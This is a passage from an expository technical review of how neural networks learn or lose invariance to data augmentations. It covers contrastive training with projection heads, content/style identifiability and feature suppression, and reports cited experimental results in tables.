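If a network still represents the alterations, its answers may be invariant only on inputs like those it was trained on. Moskalev, Sepliarskaia and colleagues tested this in *On genuine invariance learning without weight-tying* (2023), using MNIST, a set of small images of handwritten digits. They left out the nines, which look like upside-down sixes, and rotated the other digits by multiples of 90 degrees. They compared an ordinary five-layer network, trained on the rotated digits, with one whose weights were tied so that rotating a digit could not change the output.

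The ordinary network and the tied one were almost equally accurate, at 94.0% and 94.6%, but they differed in which pixels their answers depended on. Moskalev and colleagues mapped the important pixels for each orientation of a digit, turned the maps back upright and compared them. On a scale where 1 means perfect agreement, the tied network scored 1.00 and the ordinary one 0.17. They conclude that the ordinary network had learned a separate set of features for each orientation. In a two-dimensional plot of the ordinary network's second-to-last layer, rotated copies of one digit could lie far apart while staying within the region for their class. Such plots can distort distances, so I find the pixel maps more convincing.

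The team then gradually blended the digits with pictures of clothes. The ordinary network's predictions stopped being invariant even when the blend contained only a little clothing, while the tied network's stayed invariant. This makes sense if the ordinary network has separate features for each orientation, since nothing in training makes those features match on unfamiliar pictures.

Kvinge and colleagues reached a milder conclusion, that learned invariance carries over somewhat to new data. They trained convolutional networks on randomly rotated digits and measured the last hidden layer on other kinds of images. The augmented networks were much more invariant there than networks with random weights. Networks with built-in rotation invariance were more invariant still, but by a comparatively small margin.

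The two studies disagree less than they appear to, because Kvinge and colleagues measured how far a hidden layer's output moved relative to the distances between the new images, while Moskalev and colleagues looked at predictions from a fully connected network. When Kvinge and colleagues looked at predictions, they too found networks with built-in invariance more invariant than augmented ones. They also warn that apparent invariance on very unfamiliar images may only mean that a network is insensitive to them. The evidence suggests that some learned invariance persists when the data change, but is less dependable than invariance built into the architecture.

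In *Understanding Learning Invariance in Deep Linear Networks*, Duan and Montúfar (2025) study simplified networks that only multiply their input by a series of matrices. They prove that if training uses squared error and the data is augmented with every rotation of every image, the best solution is the same as for a network with built-in invariance.

A short argument shows why augmentation favours an invariant solution here:

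1. Let W be the product of the network's matrices. Replacing W with Wg, where g is one of the rotations, does not change the total loss, because the training set already contains every rotation.
2. Averaging Wg over all the rotations gives an invariant matrix, and its rank is no higher than that of W, so the same network can represent it.
3. Squared error is convex, so the loss of this average is no higher than the average of the losses, which is the loss of W itself.

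Duan and Montúfar trained a two-layer linear network with five hidden units on 1,000 digits in all four orientations. Weights for pixels that rotation maps onto each other converged to nearly the same values. At the optimum, the hidden layer is invariant as well as the output. The best solution uses all five hidden units, which makes the second matrix injective, so the output can be invariant only if the hidden layer is.

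An invariant matrix is invariant on every input, but a nonlinear network can learn separate features for each orientation, as Moskalev and colleagues' network seems to have done. Duan and Montúfar's experiments suggest that nonlinear networks may still learn invariance from enough augmented data, but that this is harder for more expressive networks.

### Penalising sensitivity directly

Engineers can also add a term to the loss that penalises sensitivity to the alterations. Hernández-García and colleagues put several altered copies of each image in every training batch. At each layer, their penalty is the average squared distance between the activations for copies of the same image, divided by the average over all pairs in the batch. Because the penalty is a ratio, the network cannot lower it just by shrinking all its activations. The penalties had a total weight of 0.1 in the loss, and the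 top layer's weight was ten times the first layer's.

With this penalty, layers became more invariant with depth, except the last one, and training took about 10% longer. Accuracy was 92.2% with the penalty and 91.5% without it, which the team calls similar. Botev and colleagues penalised only differences between copies' predicted probabilities, and also saw small gains. But Moskalev and colleagues penalised changes in the raw scores and saw accuracy fall.

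| Study | Task | What the penalty compares | Accuracy without | Accuracy with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hernández-García and colleagues | CIFAR-10 | Activations at every layer | 91.5% | 92.2% |
| Botev and colleagues | CIFAR-100 | Predicted probabilities | 75.0% | 75.9% |
| Botev and colleagues | ImageNet, a large photograph collection | Predicted probabilities | 79.3% | 80.1% |
| Moskalev and colleagues | Turned digits | Raw scores | 94.0% | 87.9% |
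| Moskalev and colleagues | Digits shifted sideways | Raw scores | 96.2% | 93.1% |

The strength of the penalty probably explains much of the difference. Moskalev and colleagues raised theirs until the maps of important pixels had a similarity of at least 0.95. They also used a small network and only 10,000 training images. A weaker penalty leaves more sensitivity. For linear networks, Duan and Montúfar prove that the best solution approaches exact invariance as the penalty grows without limit, and in their experiments finite penalties left some sensitivity.

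The strong penalty made invariance more reliable. Moskalev and colleagues' penalised networks stayed invariant as the digits were blended into images of clothes. They also kept their accuracy better than networks trained only on augmented data when the images were shifted, but not when they were rotated.

To find out why accuracy fell on the original task, the team measured how strongly a network's output can respond to any small change in its input. This measure was considerably lower in the penalised networks, for both kinds of alteration and all three versions of the penalty. The networks had become less sensitive to changes in general, which can include the differences between digits.

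Moskalev and colleagues support this with a proof about a linear network h(x) = Wx, trained only to reduce the penalty for one image and one alteration. If ε is the difference between the original and the altered image, then after training for time t the weights are

W(t) = W(0) exp(−εεᵀt)

The network's response to changes along ε fades to zero, while its response to changes at right angles to ε stays the same, so its greatest sensitivity cannot rise. Since the response fades in only one direction, this does not establish a general loss of sensitivity, and the evidence for that comes from the experiments.

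Duan and Montúfar's digit images have 196 pixels, which 90-degree rotations divide into 49 groups of four. An invariant linear network can respond only to the average of each group, so it loses three quarters of its input dimensions, even if some of them would help tell digits apart.

Nonlinear networks can be invariant without losing accuracy. Moskalev and colleagues' tied network was exactly invariant and the most accurate of the networks they compared, so the drop to 87.9% came from how the penalty produced invariance, not from invariance itself.

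## Contrastive training and the projection head

In the experiments above, networks learned from labels, and invariance was a side effect or an extra penalty. In contrastive training, the main task is to match two altered copies of the same picture. The encoder still keeps much of the information about the alterations, partly because engineers apply the loss to a projection head, which they discard after training.

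### The contrastive loss

A widely used version is SimCLR, which Chen, Kornblith and colleagues (2020) introduced in *A Simple Framework for Contrastive Learning of Visual Representations*. Each training step works as follows:

1. Take a batch of N images and alter each one twice at random, by cropping it, changing its colours and blurring it. This gives 2N copies.
2. The encoder turns each copy into a representation h. The projection head g, a small network with one hidden layer, turns h into a vector z = g(h). In SimCLR, h usually has 2,048 numbers and z has 128.
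3. For every two copies, compute the cosine similarity sim(z, z′), which is 1 if the vectors point in the same direction and −1 if they point in opposite directions.
4. For a copy i whose partner from the same image is j, compute the loss below, where the sum runs over all copies k except i itself.
5. Average this loss over all the copies, and adjust the encoder and the head together to reduce it.

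ℓ = −log [ exp(sim(zᵢ, zⱼ)/τ) / Σₖ exp(sim(zᵢ, zₖ)/τ) ]

This loss, called InfoNCE, is the log loss for identifying which of the other copies comes from the same image as copy i. With SimCLR's default batch of 4,096 images, there is one right answer and 8,190 wrong ones. The temperature τ sets how strongly the loss concentrates on the wrong answers most similar to copy i.

*Unraveling Projection Heads in Contrastive Learning* (Gui, Ma and Zhong, 2023) splits the loss into two terms. The alignment term, −sim(zᵢ, zⱼ)/τ, falls as the two partners move closer together. The uniformity term, the logarithm of the sum, falls as copies move apart, so minimizing it keeps the network from mapping every image to the same point.

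Let pₖ be the probability that the network gives to option k. A gradient update pulls zᵢ towards its partner zⱼ with a strength proportional to 1 − pⱼ, and pushes it away from each wrong option k with a strength proportional to pₖ. Once the network picks the right partner with near certainty, all these forces almost vanish, so training can stall before zᵢ and zⱼ coincide.

### A head that ignores colour

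Suppose a batch contains a buttercup and a rose, each shown once with a yellow tint and once with a blue one. For each image, the encoder outputs two numbers, (object, colour). The object number is +1 for the buttercup and −1 for the rose, and the colour number is +1 for yellow and −1 for blue. The head is the matrix W = [1 0], which keeps the object number and discards the colour number.

The encoder maps the two buttercups to (1, 1) and (1, −1). The head maps both buttercups to 1 and both roses to −1, so partners have a similarity of 1 and all other pairs −1. With τ = 0.5 the loss is 0.036, and no network could do better on this batch, because cosine similarity cannot go above 1 or below −1. As with the labelled loss earlier, a linear probe can still read the tint perfectly from the encoder's second number.

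Without the head, the loss would apply directly to the encoder's two numbers. The two buttercups would have a similarity of 0, no higher than that of a buttercup and a rose with the same tint, and the loss would be 0.76. Training would shrink the colour number. If it shrank to ±0.1, the loss would fall to 0.038, but a probe could still read the tint perfectly from the number's sign. Removing the remaining colour would reduce the loss by only 0.002.

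The loss does not reward the encoder for keeping colour either, since an encoder that output (object, 0) would have the same loss with this head.

### Reading the alterations before and after the head

Chen and colleagues suspected that the head removes information about the alterations, while the encoder below it keeps more. To test this, they trained small neural networks, called probes, to identify which alteration a picture had undergone from either the encoder's output or the head's output. Both outputs had 2,048 numbers in this test, so the head's output was not at a disadvantage for being smaller. For three of the four probing tasks, the team added one more alteration to SimCLR's training: rotation, random noise, or a Sobel filter, which picks out edges.

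| What the probe had to tell | Guessing | Before the head | After the head |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colour or greyscale | 80% | 99.3% | 97.4% |
| Which of four rotations | 25% | 67.6% | 25.6% |
| Original or with added noise | 50% | 99.5% | 59.6% |
| Original or Sobel-filtered | 50% | 96.6% | 56.3% |

The probes could hardly detect rotation after the head, but they could detect whether a picture was in greyscale almost as well as before it. Faint traces of the noise and the filter also remained. So even the layer the loss applies to kept some of the information that training was meant to remove.

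The frequency of each alteration may explain part of the difference. SimCLR removes colour from only a fifth of the copies, so two partners are both in colour or both grey 68% of the time. They have the same rotation only 25% of the time. The loss therefore penalises a head less often for keeping greyness than for keeping rotation.

We cannot tell from the 67.6% before the head whether contrastive training reduced the rotation information in the encoder, because there is no figure for an untrained encoder. Xu and Triesch (2023) made that comparison for two other signals in *CIPER*. They used videos of objects filmed in different places, such as a kitchen or a garden, and trained an encoder to match views of an object from different recording sessions. A linear probe on the encoder identified the session with 96.8% accuracy, compared with 81.3% for an untrained encoder and 99.1% for an encoder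 trained on ordinary image alterations. Training the encoder to ignore the session therefore left the session easier to decode than it was before training. However, that training used only two sessions, while the probe had to distinguish nine others, so the encoder may have learned an invariance that did not carry over to new places.

By contrast, when an encoder was trained to match views of computer-generated objects from different angles, a linear probe explained only 13% of the variance in viewpoint, compared with 11% for an untrained encoder. When Xu and Triesch added a second head to predict the alterations, the figure rose to 87%. So the encoder could represent viewpoint in a readable form, but contrastive training alone did little to make it do so. Discarding the projection head does not guarantee that a useful signal will be easy to read from the encoder.

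### Orbits and the head's metric

The flower example shows how a head can lose a property that the encoder keeps, as happens with rotation. After the head, the squared distance between two representations h and h′ is (h − h′)ᵀWᵀW(h − h′). The matrix WᵀW acts as a *metric*, a rule for measuring distance between the encoder's representations. This metric gives no weight to differences in colour, because colour lies in its *null space*, the set of directions that the matrix maps to zero.

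Chaudhry (2026), in *The Geometry of Projection Heads*, extends this to nonlinear heads, whose metric varies from place to place. Let J be the matrix of derivatives of the head's outputs with respect to its inputs. The metric at that point is G = JᵀJ, and the argument runs as follows:

1. Rotate a picture smoothly. Its representation moves along a curve in its orbit, and v is the direction of that curve at the starting point.
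2. If the head is exactly invariant to small rotations, its output has a derivative of zero with respect to the angle.
3. By the chain rule, that derivative is Jv, so Jv = 0.
4. Therefore vᵀGv = |Jv|² = 0, which puts v in the null space of G.

Chaudhry calls this a *metric singularity*. It means that the head's output does not change under a small rotation, even though the representation below it may change a lot. The encoder comes before the singularity, so discarding the head makes the information accessible again.

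To test this, Chaudhry trained a ResNet-18 with SimCLR on CIFAR-10 and rotated 15 pictures through a full circle. The average squared distance of the rotated copies from the centre of their orbit was 21.85 times smaller after the projection head than before it.

This overstates how selective the head was. In ordinary rather than squared distances, the orbits shrank by a factor of 4.76, but the distances between object classes also shrank, by a factor of 3.89. The ratio of class distance to orbit distance therefore rose by a factor of only 1.22, from 2.04 to 2.50. The standard deviations were 0.52 and 0.72, so even that gain is uncertain.

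Chaudhry also trained probes to predict the angle by which a picture had been rotated, and repeated the tests with another dataset and with ViT-Tiny, a small vision transformer:

| Network and data | Linear probe before the head | Linear probe after | Nonlinear probe before | Nonlinear probe after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 52.27% | 37.55% | 55.46% | 43.56% |
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-100 | 42.01% | 31.19% | 44.53% | 34.16% |
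| ViT-Tiny, CIFAR-10 | 40.75% | 34.92% | 44.22% | 40.87% |

For the ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, the nonlinear probe's advantage over the linear one grew from 3.19 points before the projection head to 6.01 points after it. Chaudhry takes this as evidence that the head entangles the information, putting it in a form a linear probe cannot use, rather than simply erasing it.

Entanglement explains only a small part of the loss, though. The linear probe lost 14.72 points and the nonlinear one lost 11.90, so the nonlinear probe recovered less than 3 points. The probes were small and trained for only five passes through the data, so a stronger one might recover more. On CIFAR-100, the nonlinear probe's advantage grew only from 2.52 to 2.97 points.

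In the vision transformer, distance was again a poor guide to information. Its head reduced the squared spread of the orbits by a factor of about 4,000, far more than the ResNet's head did, yet the linear probe lost only 5.83 points. Most of that reduction was general shrinkage, since the orbits became 64 times narrower while the classes moved 56 times closer together.

The theorem requires an exactly invariant head, and none of these heads was exactly invariant. The orbits still had some width after the head, and the nonlinear probe beat the linear one by several points. If the head's output had contained no information about the angle, both kinds of probe could only have guessed.

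This gap between theory and practice matters because the theorem is about how many dimensions are lost: the head's output loses one dimension of sensitivity for each independent direction of alteration. A head that multiplies a direction by 0.001 instead of zero loses no dimensions, and without noise a probe could scale the signal back up. Chaudhry's proof covers approximate invariance only by arguing that the remaining sensitivity vanishes as training approaches the minimum of the loss. The theorem also applies only to changes that can vary smoothly, such as rotation, and not to a mirror flip.

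Whether a projection head produces this collapse depends on the training loss. Chaudhry measured several published networks that still had their heads. In a vision transformer trained with DINO, a method in which one network learns to match the output of another, the head reduced the variance caused by hue changes by a factor of about 2,500. In networks trained with VICReg and Barlow Twins, which penalise correlations between features, the heads barely reduced the variance of the orbits and sometimes increased it. These heads also made the altered copies less similar to the original than they had been in the encoder.

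### Other explanations for the head

Ouyang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Projection Head is Secretly an Information Bottleneck*, describe the head as a filter that should pass on only what the contrastive task needs. Let Y be the label in some later task and R the training target, meaning which copies belong together. They prove that the encoder's information about Y has a lower bound:

I(Y;h) ≥ I(h;R) − I(h;z) + I(R;Y)

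The bound is higher when the encoder has more information about the training target and the head passes on little else. They also prove that the encoder's advantage over the head, I(Y;h) − I(Y;z), is at most H(h) − I(h;z), the information in h that the head drops. This fits SimCLR's rotation result, since the encoder would have no advantage if the head dropped nothing.

The lower bound is less useful for explaining why information about rotation survives in the encoder. By the data processing inequality, I(h;R) cannot exceed I(h;z), so the bound guarantees at most I(R;Y), the information that the training target R shares with the label Y. If the later task is to identify a random rotation, the target contains no information about it, so the bound does not guarantee that the encoder contains any.

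In experiments, the estimated bounds rose and fell with accuracy across different heads. Ouyang and colleagues could not compute mutual information exactly, so they estimated it from the similarities between representations. Such an estimate can change when a layer rescales a feature, even though the information stays the same. Their idea may still be useful in practice, since heads designed to transmit less information improved accuracy on three image datasets.

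Xue, Gan and colleagues (2024), in *Investigating the Benefits of Projection Head for Representation Learning*, explain the difference by how much weight each layer gives to a feature. They analyse a network with a linear encoder and a linear head. Each feature has a strength φ in the training data, and augmentation randomises it with probability α. If the network has room for the feature, the encoder gives it the weight

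γ = √( (1 − α)φ / (φ² + σ²) )

where σ² is the variance of the noise that augmentation adds. The encoder and head together give it the weight γ². The square arises because training tends to share the work equally between the two layers.

Suppose shape and colour are equally strong, and augmentation never changes shape but randomises colour 99% of the time. Colour then has a tenth of shape's weight in the encoder's output and a hundredth in the head's output. A linear probe could recover colour from either, but would need more labelled examples with the head's output. The head's output can be the better choice for a feature that augmentation does not change.

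In a linear model, a feature that augmentation always randomises has zero weight in both layers. Such a model therefore can't explain why probes could still read rotation from SimCLR's encoder, since the rotations in that test were completely random. Xue and colleagues also show that with nonlinear layers, an encoder can learn features that are entirely missing from the head's output.

Gui and colleagues found that even a linear head can affect accuracy on later tasks. They froze a trained encoder and trained a linear head on top of it at five temperatures. A linear classifier on the head's output was more accurate at higher temperatures. An invertible linear head removes no information, but it stretches some directions and shrinks others, and a classifier trained in the ordinary way relies more easily on the stretched ones. Xue and colleagues object that engineers train the encoder and head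 together, so an analysis with a frozen encoder does not explain why adding a head improves the encoder.

These accounts describe what the head filters out or weakens, but a head can also make some information easier to read. Aubret, Triesch and Teulière (2026), in *Your Self-Supervised Projection Head Captures Object Co-Occurrence Statistics*, estimate that in about 15% of the crop pairs used in typical training, the two crops show different kinds of object. One crop of a dining table might show a fork and the other a plate of food. The loss then pulls the representations of forks and food together, because the two often appear in the same picture.

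To test this, Aubret and colleagues cut single objects out of photographs, so that the background couldn't reveal where an object belonged. They then measured whether a network represented two kinds of object more similarly when those objects often appear together in ordinary scenes. In a vision transformer trained with DINO, the rank correlation between similarity and co-occurrence was 0.09 at the end of the encoder and 0.33 in one of the head's layers. But the encoder was better at recognising the objects. Given one example of each category, it matched 92.9% of images to the right category, compared with 90.3% for that layer of the head and 86.0% for the head's last layer.

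The head has no information about an object that the encoder lacks, but it arranges the information so that co-occurrence is easier to use. Besides removing alterations, the head may bring different objects closer together because they appear in the same scenes, which could also help explain why its output is worse for classification.

### Training without a head

Chen and colleagues compared networks trained on ImageNet with no projection head, a linear head and a nonlinear head. A linear classifier on the encoder's output was most accurate with the nonlinear head, about 3 points less accurate with the linear head, and more than 10 points less accurate with no head. In networks with a nonlinear head, classification was also more than 10 points less accurate from the head's output than from the layer before it.

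Chaudhry found a similar pattern with deeper heads on CIFAR-10. As the head grew from one linear layer to three layers, probe accuracy on the later task rose from 68.1% to 75.2% at the encoder and fell from 64.2% to 51.1% at the head's output. The deeper heads also compressed the orbits more. These results support the idea that the head meets training demands that the encoder would otherwise have to meet, although the experiment does not separate the effect of invariance from other effects of a larger head.

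Xue and colleagues argue that training without a head gives much the same result as training with one and using its output, because in both cases the later task uses the layer to which the loss was applied. In a deep network trained without a head, the last layers of the encoder would then act much as a head does. SimCLR's results fit this argument, since both options were more than 10 points worse than the usual practice of training with a head and then discarding it. But the probes for rotation and greyscale used only networks trained with a head, so they do not show how much of that information an encoder trained without one would keep.

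Discarding the head is still the usual practice, as Schliebitz, Tapken and Atzmueller (2026) note in *Radial Basis Function Networks as Projection Heads in Self-Supervised Learning*. They consider this wasteful and propose a type of head whose learned settings can help engineers judge the encoder's quality without labels. They also cite earlier work which found that the best place to cut a network depends on how closely the new task matches the training task. An engineer who needs a signal that training was meant to suppress may therefore have to remove more than the head.

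## Which features go, by being varied or by being crowded out

Contrastive training can drop a feature from the encoder as well as from the projection head. If augmentation keeps changing a feature, it differs between two copies of the same photograph, and the network can lower its loss by ignoring it. A network may also fail to learn a feature that augmentation never changes, because easier features are enough to tell the photographs apart.

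### Content and style

*Self-Supervised Learning with Data Augmentations Provably Isolates Content from Style* (von Kügelgen, Sharma and colleagues, 2021) proves a theorem about what happens to features that augmentation changes. It assumes that a function f renders each picture x from a list of factors, x = f(c, s). The *content* c is the factors that augmentation never changes, and the *style* s is those it may change. An altered copy is therefore x̃ = f(c, s̃). If the only augmentation is a random tint, a flower's shape is content and its tint is style.

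The encoder g outputs as many numbers as there are content factors, each between 0 and 1. Training minimises

E‖g(x) − g(x̃)‖² − H(g(x))

The two terms have the same effects as the alignment and uniformity terms of InfoNCE. The entropy term H favors representations spread evenly over the available space. InfoNCE approaches a loss of this kind as the number of wrong options grows.

The team proves that any smooth encoder that reaches the minimum computes g(x) = h(c), where h is invertible. Its output determines all of the content and does not respond to style. The argument runs as follows:

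1. Some function of the content alone spreads the representations perfectly evenly. An encoder that computes it also gives both copies the same representation, so no encoder can have a lower loss.
2. Any other encoder that reaches the minimum must therefore also match the copies exactly and spread its output evenly.
3. If its output depended on style anywhere, it would do so over a whole region of pictures, because the encoder is smooth. Some copies in that region would then fail to match, so the output can depend only on content.
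4. A smooth function that spreads the content evenly over a space of the same dimension must be invertible, so the encoder has lost none of the content.

This requires the rendering function to be smooth and invertible, so that a picture determines its factors. The factors must vary continuously, and nearly every combination of them must be possible. Each style factor must have some chance of changing, and when it changes, it must be able to reach any value close to its current one.

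### When the assumptions bend

A factor that augmentation never varies counts as content, even if the engineers consider it a nuisance. If no augmentation changes the brightness pattern that a particular scanner produces, the theorem predicts that the encoder will keep it. Von Kügelgen and colleagues therefore advise choosing augmentations carefully in medical imaging.

The theorem applies however small the changes are. Suppose augmentation can shift a picture's brightness by at most 0.01 on a scale from 0 to 1. An encoder that matches copies exactly must represent brightness 0.50 the same way as 0.51, 0.51 the same way as 0.52, and so on, so it must represent every brightness the same way.

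Real training does not reach an exact minimum. If one output number equals the brightness, a brightness shift of 0.01 adds only 0.0001 to the squared distance between the copies, while a shift of 0.5 adds 0.25. Weak augmentation therefore barely penalizes the network for keeping brightness. Training may even favor keeping it, because von Kügelgen and colleagues found that encoders with more output numbers than content factors used the spare ones for style, which raises the entropy.

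Style can also depend on content. To test this, the team generated data by mixing five content numbers and five style numbers with a small random network, then trained an encoder on the data with InfoNCE. They used nonlinear regression to predict the original numbers from the encoder's output and scored the predictions by R², the share of variance explained.

| Chance that each style factor changes | Dependence between factors | Content | Style |
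|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | None | 1.00 | 0.07 |
| 75% | None | 1.00 | 0.06 |
| 75% | Within content and within style | 0.98 | 0.37 |
| 75% | The same, and style depends on content | 0.99 | 0.80 |

When the content factors were correlated, about three output numbers were enough to represent them. The encoder had five, and the team thinks it used the spare capacity for style, which would explain the rise to 0.37.

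The further rise to 0.80 occurred instead because the style numbers were partly a linear function of the content numbers, which made much of the style predictable from the content. Similarly, in the earlier sunflower example, the flower's usual colour could be predicted from its shape. Stronger augmentation would not prevent this, since the encoder has to keep the content.

### Rendered objects with known factors

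To test ordinary augmentations, von Kügelgen and colleagues rendered pictures of seven objects, such as a teapot and a hare. They knew each object's position, rotation and hue, the background's hue, and the position and hue of a spotlight. They trained a ResNet-18 with eight outputs, and compared augmenting the finished picture with rendering it again after changing only chosen factors.

| Alteration | Object class (accuracy) | Object position (R²) | Object rotation (R²) | Object hue (R²) | Background hue (R²) |
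|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colour distortion | 0.42 | 0.61 | 0.33 | 0.10 | 0.01 |
| Large crops | 0.28 | 0.09 | 0.02 | 0.87 | 1.00 |
| Small crops | 0.14 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 |
| Small crops and colour distortion | 1.00 | 0.69 | 0.56 | 0.30 | 0.02 |
| New rendering with other hues | 1.00 | 0.59 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.00 |

As the theorem predicts, colour distortion removed nearly all the information about hue, and crops removed most of the information about position. None of these alterations changes the object's class, so class should count as content in every row. But with small crops alone, a classifier identified the class 14% of the time, which is chance for seven classes, while the background hue could be predicted perfectly.

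Adding colour distortion to the small crops raised class accuracy to 100%, and the background hue could no longer be predicted from the representation. So the network could learn the class, but did not when it could match the copies by background hue. Object position also became easier to predict, although the crops still varied it. In these pictures an object's position depends on its class, so some of the position information probably came back with the class.

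The team gives several reasons why the theorem might fail here. Colour distortion produces colour combinations that the rendering process never would, and augmenting the finished picture often changes several factors at once. The theorem also assumes unlimited data and a perfectly minimised loss.

Removing the last layer helped recover the class in some cases but not in others. After training with colour distortion, class accuracy was 71% in a 100-number layer before the output, compared with 42% at the output. After training with small crops, it was only 20% in the earlier layer.

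### Predicting the alterations

*Collateral loss* is useful information that disappears along with a nuisance signal. Lee and colleagues' flower experiment, described at the start, is an example. They trained their networks with SimSiam, a method that matches two copies of a picture without comparing them to other pictures. They estimated how much colour information remained by measuring how well the features could be paired with histograms of the pictures' colours.

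As Lee and colleagues strengthened the colour changes, accuracy also fell on Food, a set of photographs of dishes. Stronger changes removed more colour information, whereas at the theorem's exact minimum even a weak change would remove all of it. With the usual colour changes, a linear classifier correctly identified which of six ways the team had reordered a picture's colour channels only 24.7% of the time, when guessing would be right 16.7% of the time.

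In the second training task, added as a remedy, a small network receives the encoder's features for both copies and predicts how their augmentation settings differed. For colour, these settings are brightness, contrast, saturation and hue. Predicting the colour differences requires the encoder to represent the colours of both copies, while the original loss still makes the copies match after the projection head.

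| Added prediction task | Flowers | Food | STL-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 59.2% | 34.0% | 85.2% |
| Cropping | 62.1% | 35.7% | 86.0% |
| Colour | 71.1% | 40.3% | 85.6% |
| Both | 72.2% | 41.6% | 85.7% |

Predicting colour alone accounts for most of the gain on flowers. Keeping the colour information did not make the networks worse at classifying photographs from STL-10, the dataset they were trained on. Their accuracy at identifying the order of the colour channels rose from 24.7% to 60.5%, although training had never included reordered channels. The benefit was smaller for a ResNet-50 trained on a hundred categories of ImageNet, whose accuracy on flowers rose from 88.1% to 90.7%.

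Matching still matters, since a network trained only to predict colour changes reached just 61.1% on STL-10, although its 54.4% on flowers was not far below ordinary SimSiam.

Zhang and Ma (2022), in *Rethinking the Augmentation Module in Contrastive Learning*, give the augmentation settings to the projection head instead of training the network to predict them. If the head receives the strength of a copy's colour shift, it can correct for the shift, and the encoder can keep the colours. They also apply a separate contrastive loss at each of four depths. The shallowest loss uses only the most basic augmentations, and each deeper one adds another, so that the less important invariances affect only the deeper layers.

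### Separate spaces for separate alterations

Xiao, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *What Should Not Be Contrastive in Contrastive Learning*, train one encoder with several projection heads. If the augmentations are rotation and colour changes, one head learns to match copies of a picture that differ in both. A second head matches only copies with the same rotation and treats copies at other angles as wrong answers. A third does the same for colour. The shared encoder therefore has to represent both the angle and the colour.

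The team compared this with MoCo, a contrastive method that takes its wrong options from a stored queue of earlier pictures. A linear classifier on the encoder had to identify which of four ways a picture was turned:

| Training | Rotation accuracy | Accuracy on 100 ImageNet categories |
|---|---|---|
| MoCo without rotation | 61.1% | 81.0% |
| MoCo with rotation | 43.3% | 79.4% |
| Separate heads with rotation | 65.2% | 80.2% |

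Rotation therefore became easier to read than in a network that had never been trained to ignore it. Using heads for both colour and rotation raised accuracy on iNaturalist, a collection of photographs of about a thousand species, from MoCo's 36.2% to 44.0%, but lowered ImageNet accuracy from 81.0% to 79.2%. Joining the features from the heads' own branches avoided that drop, giving 46.1% on iNaturalist and 81.2% on ImageNet.

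Music offers a cleaner test, because some alterations directly change properties that people want to predict. Pitch shifting changes a recording's key, and time stretching changes its tempo. *Leave-One-EquiVariant* (Guinot, Quinton and Fazekas, 2024) trained networks on three-second clips, with alterations such as noise, filtering and reverb. It then added pitch shifts of up to four semitones, time stretching of up to 30%, or both, each with a 50% chance.

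Their version of separate heads tracks which alterations each copy received. The pitch head matches only copies whose pitch was not shifted. The table gives the scores of small networks trained on the frozen encoder. The key score gives partial credit for musically reasonable errors.

| Added alteration | Key, ordinary training | Key, separate heads | Tempo, ordinary training | Tempo, separate heads |
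|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 57.4 | – | 70.4 | – |
| Pitch shifting | 16.7 | 38.9 | 72.1 | 71.3 |
| Time stretching | 64.7 | 60.0 | 36.0 | 71.2 |
| Both | 15.9 | 40.0 | 65.1 | 70.0 |

Pitch shifting lowered the key score by 40.7 points, and the separate heads recovered 22.2 of them. Time stretching lowered the tempo score, but the heads recovered the whole loss. Anyone who mainly needs to identify keys would still do better without pitch shifting. However, pitch shifting improved the tempo score, time stretching improved the key score, and both made the network slightly better at predicting general tags for a piece.

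Time stretching alone nearly halved the tempo score in the table, but time stretching combined with pitch shifting lowered it only from 70.4 to 65.1, which is hard to explain. Guinot and colleagues suggest that pitch shifts are easier to detect in three-second clips, so the network may have overfitted to them, but they did not test this.

In another version, each head had its own final block of the encoder. Key was most readable from the pitch block, which scored 43.0, while the tempo block scored 30.0. The block meant to ignore every alteration still scored 39.0. A network of the same size, whose heads all learned to ignore every alteration, scored only 15.1 with its blocks combined. The other heads had probably kept information about key in the shared layers, and some of it passed into the block meant to ignore every alteration.

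### Features lost without being varied

An encoder may not learn a feature even when it is the same in both copies of a picture. Xiao and colleagues rotated both copies by the same angle, so the angle counts as content because it never differs within a pair. Accuracy at predicting the angle was only 45.5%, compared with 43.3% when the copies were rotated independently and 61.1% without rotation.

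Chen, Luo and Li (2020) call this *feature suppression* in *Intriguing Properties of Contrastive Losses*. For example, a network trained without colour augmentation can match two crops by their overall colours, and it then learns less about the objects in them. Chen, Luo and Li built three datasets in which they could control how strongly two features competed.

In the first experiment, they pasted copies of a handwritten digit onto each ImageNet photograph. The two augmented versions of each image that SimCLR compared had the same digit and the same object. As the number of different digit images grew, SimCLR's features became better for recognising digits and much worse for recognising objects. Networks trained on the ImageNet labels were hardly affected.

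The second dataset placed two digits on a blank canvas 112 pixels wide. One digit was always 20 pixels wide, while the width of the other ranged from 20 to 80. This table shows how accurately a linear classifier recognised the small digit after training:

| Width of the other digit | SimCLR, temperature 0.2 | SimCLR, temperature 0.05 | Training with labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 98.7% | 97.8% | 99.1% |
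| 40 | 98.3% | 96.2% | 99.2% |
| 50 | 87.5% | 96.5% | 99.2% |
| 60 | 24.9% | 88.5% | 99.1% |
| 80 | 20.3% | 39.9% | 99.0% |

An untrained network scored about 16.5%, so at the higher temperature SimCLR learned almost nothing about the small digit once the other was large enough, though it recognised the other digit with at least 97.7% accuracy throughout. Random cropping sometimes cuts out a small digit, but this can't fully explain the result, because SimCLR learned the small digit well when the other was equally small. Having several objects was not a problem in itself, since accuracy stayed near 99% with eight digits of equal size on the canvas.

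For the third dataset, Chen, Luo and Li gave each picture a random number, written in binary as extra channels alongside red, green and blue. Augmentation did not change these channels. On CIFAR-10, fewer than 15 added bits were enough to make the network ignore the picture completely. Neither other contrastive losses nor larger batches prevented this.

A rough calculation shows why so few bits are enough. Fifteen bits can form 32,768 codes, so about 97% of the pictures in a batch of 1,024 would have a unique code. The network can therefore find nearly every partner by its code, and once it does, the forces in the contrastive loss almost vanish. Larger batches make shared codes more common, but each extra bit doubles the batch size required, so 30 bits would need more than a billion pictures. The extra bits had much less effect on a variational autoencoder, which learns by reconstructing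 its input.

These datasets are artificial, as the paper acknowledges, but they help explain why engineers use strong colour changes. Removing colour information forces the network to learn about objects.

### A low loss does not prevent suppression

In *Can contrastive learning avoid shortcut solutions?*, Robinson, Sun and colleagues (2021) define a feature as suppressed, or absent from the representation, if the encoder's representations have the same distribution whatever the feature's value. They prove that, under certain conditions, some encoders that suppress a given feature reach the lowest possible InfoNCE loss, and so do some that keep it.

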